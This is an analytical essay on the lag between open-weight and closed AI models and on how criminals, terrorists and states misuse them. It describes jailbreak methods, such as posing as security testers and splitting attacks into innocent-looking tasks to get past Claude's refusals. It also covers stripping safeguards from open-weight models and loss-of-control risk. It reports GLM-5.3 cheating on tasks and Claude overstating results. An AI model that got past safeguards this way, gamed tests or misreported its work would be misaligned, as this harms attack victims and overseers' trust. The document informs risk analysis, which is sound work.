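Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by giving it the same tests, finding the first closed model that did at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

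A lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model arrives. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best, so its lag had grown to 93 days. This growth raises the average lag. Suppose every new open-weight model is 60 days behind at release, and a new one appears every 90 days. The lag then climbs from 60 days to 150 before it drops back to 60, and its average is 105. It could accurately be described as two months if measured at release, or three and a half if averaged over time.

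All these figures describe past lags. A government worried about today's best closed model wants to know when anyone will be able to download its equal, and nobody can measure that until it has happened. Past lags are a guide, but extending a trend is risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the shrinking lag on one general index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, but used a different index, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast. Dborin didn't rely on the forecast anyway, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

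### General ability

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January, on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

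That rule is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each model's uncertainty range includes the other's score, so it is quite possible that Kimi K2.6 was the better model. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

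The average difference in ability was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this index the lag had grown slightly.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose tests to suit each one, because developers soon master any test, which makes it useless for comparing models. They found that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the present era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

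Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which models are compared. Cloutier and colleagues also report that GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and by that comparison the latest drop in the lag would be well under half. The choice of tests matters even more. Raschka's figure of 130 days for R1 runs from the release of o1-preview to the release of R1 in January 2025. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek didn't close the gap until it released an improved version in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

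### Hacking ability

Governments have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones most carefully for cyberattacks, where an open-weight model could do harm quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest are suited to a technical person with little security experience, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require ten years in the field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well in June 2026 as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

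AISI also tests models on simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks are also easier than many real targets, since nobody is defending them and clumsy attacks set off no alarm.

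The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who waits a few months for a comparable open-weight model may therefore be able to afford many more attempts.

Independent testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in hacking ability and equal to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in overall ability. CAISI estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time.

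AISI warned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close within months. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though some scores on the index come from only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, agrees that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete attacks on its own. It says Mythos Preview was the first model to do this.

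In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Much of the difference between this lag and AISI's shorter estimate of four to seven months comes from the end date used. Epoch AI's estimate runs to its publication in mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai was due to release the parameters. Measured to that planned release, the lag would be about five months.

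### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models differ most between public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up. The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more on the public questions, or on very similar tasks, than the leading closed developers do. Testing errors may also account for part of the difference. To keep private questions from a model's developer, testers often run open-weight models through other companies' services, which sometimes run the models slightly wrong.

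CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers, and it still found the same pattern:

| Test (per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
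| Building attacks on a browser component, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the science questions alone, there appears to be no lag, but those questions are now too easy to separate these models. Z.ai placed its own model, GLM-5.2, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Secrecy can't fully explain the difference, because the test with the lowest scores in the table is public.

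Open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the test attack "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable models finished it six and seven times. The security firm Irregular found a similar gap on its own long scenarios. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so early in 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in the summer. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of hacking knowledge. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded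 for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

How much reliability matters depends on who is using the model. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try again for $46, but it would not be enough for a spy who has one chance to enter a well-defended network unnoticed.

The measured lags also understate how long a dangerous ability stays with the company that first had it, because they count from a closed model's public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which puts 114 days between the end of training and the release of Fable. If a developer keeps a model to itself for 114 days and an open-weight model matches it five months after its release, the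 developer has had that level of ability for nearly nine months before the public can download it. Developers of open-weight models also hold back finished models, so they aren't necessarily nine months behind in their research.

### What it takes to run one

Downloading a model's parameters costs almost nothing, but running the model requires enough memory to hold them. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a format that stores each parameter in one byte, so the parameters alone take up about 700 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Five H200s would hold the parameters but leave almost no room for the text the model is working on, so in practice a user would want a server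 with eight. If each chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the server costs about $400 to $600 a day, which a criminal gang can easily afford, as can many individuals.

Kimi K3 is four times as large. It would fill the memory of about 20 H200s at one byte per parameter, or about ten at half a byte. This is still a very small fraction of what training requires. A customer who doesn't mind being monitored can also rent the model from a hosting company and pay only for the text it processes.

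Models small enough to run on a gaming PC are further behind. The largest graphics cards for gamers have 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware match the best models of a year earlier or less. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 suggest that this still held. A model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series with 35 billion parameters, small enough for such a card, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the general index. Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had passed that level.

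That comparison is rough. The uncertainty range for the small model runs from 141 to 151, Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing a model to fit in less memory can make it somewhat worse. Small models also tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Even so, someone with a good gaming PC can probably run, in private, a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling a year ago.

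### Stealing the parameters

All of this assumes that outsiders wait for somebody to publish a model. A thief who copies a closed model's parameters gains its capabilities immediately, and can take a model its developer has decided not to release. The thief needs the same chips as any other user to run it, but that is little obstacle for a state.

RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report that Anthropic cited when it weakened its own promises:

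| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not after this target in particular |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

The first two levels consist largely of measures that any competent company takes. The upper levels interfere much more with daily work because they require the developer to strictly limit who and what can access the parameters. RAND had called the fifth level not yet possible.

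Developers publish only general descriptions of their defences, since details would help attackers. Anthropic's narrowed standard of May 2025 is meant to stop criminal groups but not the most capable states. It is close to RAND's third security level, except that it does not cover sophisticated insiders. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters. Because the models are large, this makes copying them slow. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, and the developer might well notice in that time. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the parameters out on a disk.

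Outsiders can't tell how well such defences work, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. Restricting a model to a limited group has already failed at least once. In early 2023 Meta gave the parameters of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online.

If the leading developers keep improving their models as fast as they have, a stolen model will stay at the frontier for only a few months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or have enough chips and skill to continue the work. For a state that already has the chips and skill, a theft at the right moment could be worth far more than the few months it saves, because the stolen model could help build the next one.

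### What a few months are worth

Most of these estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind, with longer lags on private tests. If a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, a lag that short seriously weakens the claim that only a few developers matter. The world then has only those months to prepare, plus however long the first developer kept its model private. Defenders can use that time, but no alignment method extends it. People who expect catastrophe to come this way have good reason to care more about what developers publish and how well they guard their models' parameters.

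The claim holds up better against loss of control. If an AI system can escape correction only once it is capable enough, the first systems with that ability will belong to the few developers at the frontier, and nobody else will have one for some months. If those developers can't control them, the disaster may happen before any careless follower could cause one. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. The newest abilities, including those that would help a system break out of its developer's control, were still appearing at a few developers first.

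The followers would soon build similar systems and need to control them too. A short lag therefore means that more developers need alignment methods within the same year. This makes a method much more valuable if the leaders publish it and others can apply it cheaply than if the leaders keep it to themselves.

The public's lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but Alibaba has sold access to at least one of its largest, Qwen3-Max, without publishing the parameters. If all four companies handled their new models this way, criminals and hobbyists would fall further behind, while the companies' own lag would not change.

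It would not stop the models already published from becoming more capable, though. Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, including scores at building attacks that doubled in about two months. Most downloaders lack Z.ai's chips and expert staff, but anyone with similar resources could have started from the same place, because the parameters of GLM-5.2 had been public since June.

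## Criminals and lone hackers

Criminals and lone hackers cannot train a frontier model, so what they can do with AI depends on the models that companies sell or give away. They have to get past the developer's monitoring to misuse a closed model, but nobody monitors how they use an open-weight one.

### Renting a model or downloading one

Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking as well as biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jailbreaks can bypass such controls. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit the jailbreaks they discover in its Fable 5 model so that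 it can fix them.

Hacking is a difficult subject to police because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help companies scan their own code for flaws, but someone planning a break-in may ask for the same help. Refusing everyone would deprive defenders of a useful tool, but the developer can't help everyone without also helping thieves. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their strongest hacking models.

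Criminals get around these obstacles through a small market in stolen access keys, jailbreaks and chatbots made for fraud. Ransomware analyst Roye Bass said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that attackers no longer need this market because they can run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and have it write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who runs the model can permanently remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic.

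That big difference matters less than it seems to. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse much more stubbornly, the training would have stopped people who use the model through a hosting service or don't know how to modify it, but a competent gang with its own server would soon have got around it.

### What developers have caught

Most well-documented cases involve closed models, because their developers have records of what users asked for. In August 2025 Anthropic's threat intelligence team described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. Claude helped break into the networks, selected which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threats. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought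 a campaign like this would otherwise have needed a team.

When Anthropic discovered the operation, it banned the accounts, built a classifier to recognise similar behaviour and passed technical details to the authorities. The monitoring ended the campaign and probably made the next one harder, but it came too late to protect the 17 organisations the criminal had already attacked.

The same report described someone who charged $400 to $1,200 a copy for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not have written the difficult parts without Claude. AI let a person with little skill make a product that used to require a good programmer, whereas it mainly gave the extortionist speed and scale.

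OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 describe less dramatic cases. In one, a Russian-speaking malware developer split the work across short-lived accounts to avoid attention. OpenAI found and banned the accounts, and saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely. In October 2025 the company concluded that most of the offenders it caught were using AI to speed up schemes they already ran, without gaining new kinds of attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as others used it to run one.

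The cases from 2026 involve more serious subjects. Anthropic has reported misuse of its models in surveillance and conventional weapons development, by people who already found the models useful for it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a September disclosure that users had used Claude "in ways that could support" biological weapons work. "Could support" is a broad description, since much of the knowledge needed to make a disease worse is also needed to treat it. Some of these users may have worked for governments rather than for themselves.

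AI developers' reports of criminal misuse are an unrepresentative sample of crimes committed with AI. A developer can report only what it notices on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. It also has a reason to favor vivid cases, because they make its model look powerful and the company look alert. Nobody keeps comparable records for downloaded models, so crimes committed with them could be rarer than the reported ones or far more common.

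Security researchers see part of what the developers miss, because they collect malware after criminals have used it. One of them told Axios in June 2026 that much of the AI-written malware they had found was not very good. Many criminals wanted to use AI to attack on a much larger scale, but few yet had the skill.

### Tests of what open-weight models can do

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the result with o3,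 a closed model that OpenAI had released in April.

In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on all the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. In hacking, the modification hardly helped. Gpt-oss still scored lower than o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly for mundane reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching code in private, but not when trying to stay unnoticed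 on somebody else's network.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model had not reached the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had an interest in these results because they supported publishing the model, but it also had better tools for making gpt-oss dangerous than almost any criminal. A more serious limitation is that most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues also did not modify the competing open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were.

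They warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to what people can already download. Every developer can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but a long series of such releases can still end with a very dangerous model. They also thought that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level.

A year later, the results for hacking looked very different. Fasano and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser, and it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent). Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded 56 times, a difference small enough to be chance. The figures appear in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb.

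An attacker with a 12 per cent success rate can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may exploit one flaw easily and never manage another. The tests also stop at a working attack, while a thief still has to get it to the victims, make money from it and avoid arrest.

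### Attacks built from published repairs

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the narrower and more practical task of turning security repairs into attacks. Mozilla publishes repairs to the source code of its Firefox browser some time before users receive them in an update. Anyone who reads a repair during that time can learn about a flaw that most users still have. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

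For the fixes that Anthropic studied in its own work on Firefox, the median time between publication and release was 19 days. That is fast by industry standards, and Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. Mozilla has also started releasing small updates roughly every week instead of every month. Plenty of other software updates much more slowly, or only when its owner remembers to update it.

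An earlier experiment gives some idea of the pace. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that it had spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6 attack Firefox. The model succeeded only twice, with crude attacks that worked only in Anthropic's test environment. Each crude attack therefore cost about $2,000 with a leading closed model. About seven months later, each working attack with a free model cost $1,000. The tasks differed, so the costs are only roughly comparable.

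Lee's result is also limited to flaws that had already been found and repaired, and each attack stops working on a computer once its owner installs the update. Mozilla can reduce the danger by shortening the delay between repairing a flaw and updating users' computers, whatever Z.ai does about its model. Better alignment would not help, since a perfectly obedient model would build the attack for anyone who asked.

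Defenders can also use these models. Anthropic gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview before anyone could download a comparable model, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Another expert in the article called this overstated. Delangue's point holds for companies that install fixes quickly, but small businesses and hospitals with old machines often don't.

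### The PHP flaws

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, argued that this weakened the case for banning such models. It does, a little, but attackers could have used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack without anyone finding out that the model was involved. Developers have no records of how people use downloaded models, and investigators who find malicious software usually can't tell which model helped to write it.

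Two weeks later, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, gave a better test. A wave of attacks on websites would be visible whichever model the attackers used. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers had found the flaws in security audits with models from OpenAI and Google. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that criminals would use AI to build attacks before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

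By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of the feared mass exploitation. So some people had working attacks within five days and were looking for targets, but they had not taken over large numbers of real websites, or at least nobody had noticed.

Five days is a short time, and some intruders wait for weeks before they use their access. The emergency measures may also explain much of the outcome. If so, the case shows that defenders can cope when they get a warning, work quickly and are willing to take major websites partly offline. Doing that every month would be harder. Still, powerful open-weight models were available, the flaws were critical and the targets were widespread, so anyone who thinks that one careless release of a capable model is almost certain to cause a catastrophe should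 have expected a worse week.

Even a much worse outcome would have fallen far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, though attacks on a large share of the world's websites might conceivably cost enough to count as a catastrophe in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. Most crime is smaller than that because thieves want their victims to be able to pay.

### Terrorism

Terrorists don't need anyone to pay, so they are closer to the people Bostrom worries about. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) assume that such an attack has happened and look for its causes in particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments. Casper is the same researcher who doubts that anyone can "solve" AI safety. The paper also makes nine predictions about how the first major AI-assisted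 cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur, and describes two hypothetical scenarios.

Events could prove the predictions wrong, which is not true of most warnings about terrorism. But they concern the *first* major attack, so nobody can fully check them until one has happened. The paper's way of dividing the blame is more useful for the dispute about alignment. A terrorist who cannot train a model depends on choices that other people made earlier, such as what to include in the training data, whether to publish the parameters and whether to host a dangerous version. Each of these choices is an opportunity to prevent the attack.

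Specialists in terrorism are often more sceptical. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center argues that many of the predicted threats are still hypothetical and based more on worst-case speculation than on anything terrorists have done. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable, and easy to get and adapt. That preference could also lead them to AI, since dynamite was a sophisticated invention before it became cheap and reliable, and open-weight models are quickly becoming cheap. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A group that can produce convincing videos in twenty languages may well win more recruits, but that falls far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

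Developers may also be preparing for the wrong kind of attack. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to take conventional terrorism as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to hire people who understand it. If terrorists do prefer simple methods, this is sensible advice for saving lives, but it is less relevant to preventing the end of civilisation, for which biological weapons remain the main concern. The tests of gpt-oss give only limited reassurance about biological weapons, because they measured answers to questions rather than work in a laboratory, and the model is now more than a year old.

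### Safeguards, control and the copied model

The argument that bad actors will bypass safety work is strong for safeguards on open-weight models. Even years of excellent research on making these models refuse consistently would do very little to stop a determined criminal.

Research on safeguards that survive modification could change it more. Wallace and colleagues think developers will probably need such methods to keep releasing open-weight models safely. One idea is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes less of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes a model considerably harder to misuse in biology, even after tampering. Removing only some of the data may not be enough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well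 in biology as a comparable model without the cuts. Hacking knowledge is even harder to leave out, because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which customers pay for.

Safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but they are worth more than those on downloadable models. It takes some months for a downloadable model to match the best closed ones, and during that time a criminal who wants the best model has to get past a developer who is watching. The safeguards failed 17 times before Anthropic caught the extortionist, but the ban did work, and there would have been no account to ban if the extortionist had used a downloaded model.

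The case against research on loss of control is much weaker, because criminals use models whose basic behaviour others have trained, and they want those models to stay obedient. If a developer makes a model obey more reliably, every criminal with a copy benefits. This is bad for their victims, but it also makes the copies less likely to do something that nobody wanted.

Current open-weight models are not that reliable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3 on long simulated attacks, also caught it breaking instructions. A company that runs such a model can at least monitor it and switch it off. A lone hacker who leaves it working overnight on a stolen server probably won't monitor it, so the training it received before release may be the only thing keeping it under control. But if someone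 wants a system to run out of control, an obedient model might help them build one. In that case, the developer's decision to publish the parameters matters more than how well it aligned the model.

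## States as users, sources of pressure and regulators

A government can misuse AI models as criminals do, with more staff and more patience. Unlike criminals, who have to take models as developers release them, it can also order a developer to change a model, force the model off the market, or ruin the company by taking its business elsewhere. The same powers let a government make every developer on its territory take precautions, which nobody else can do.

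### Spies who rented an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

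Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target's systems, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the break-in. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value, and the human review took five to twenty minutes. People chose the targets and decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

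Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The hackers told it that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company banned the accounts over the following ten days.

Many outsiders doubted this account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant's complaint that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first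 AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, was sceptical of the 90 per cent figure. She thought the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction, partly because people had to correct Claude's mistakes. Anthropic had itself reported these mistakes, saying that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

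The percentage also depends on how one counts, because ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government ministry may matter more than four hours spent scanning it.

Anthropic's next big case had better evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described an espionage operation that it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. The group had set up AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite it until they didn't. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. This time Anthropic named the malware and included indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already published its own report on one of the group's methods. Anthropic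 also found that criminals and lone operators were now running attacks the way the Chinese group had in 2025.

Both states have skilled hackers, yet these groups chose a service whose owner could watch them. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient than anything they could run privately. If so, Anthropic can catch such groups only while its models stay well ahead of those the groups can download. The Chinese case is also a real example of the trade-off between alignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, because a more honest Claude would have been more useful to the spies.

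### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that select and attack targets without a human.

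Much of what is known about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. According to the order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The department could probably have broken the contract without Anthropic noticing, but it wanted the company's permission.

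Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough, and he had offered to work with the department on improving them. Better alignment research would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but not his objection to mass surveillance.

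A department spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement and was making "a simple, common-sense request", according to the trade magazine Security Management. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a similar argument more calmly. In it, the institute's Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. It is weaker if the law has fallen behind what AI makes possible, as Amodei complained it had on surveillance.

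On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then told all military contractors to stop doing business with it.

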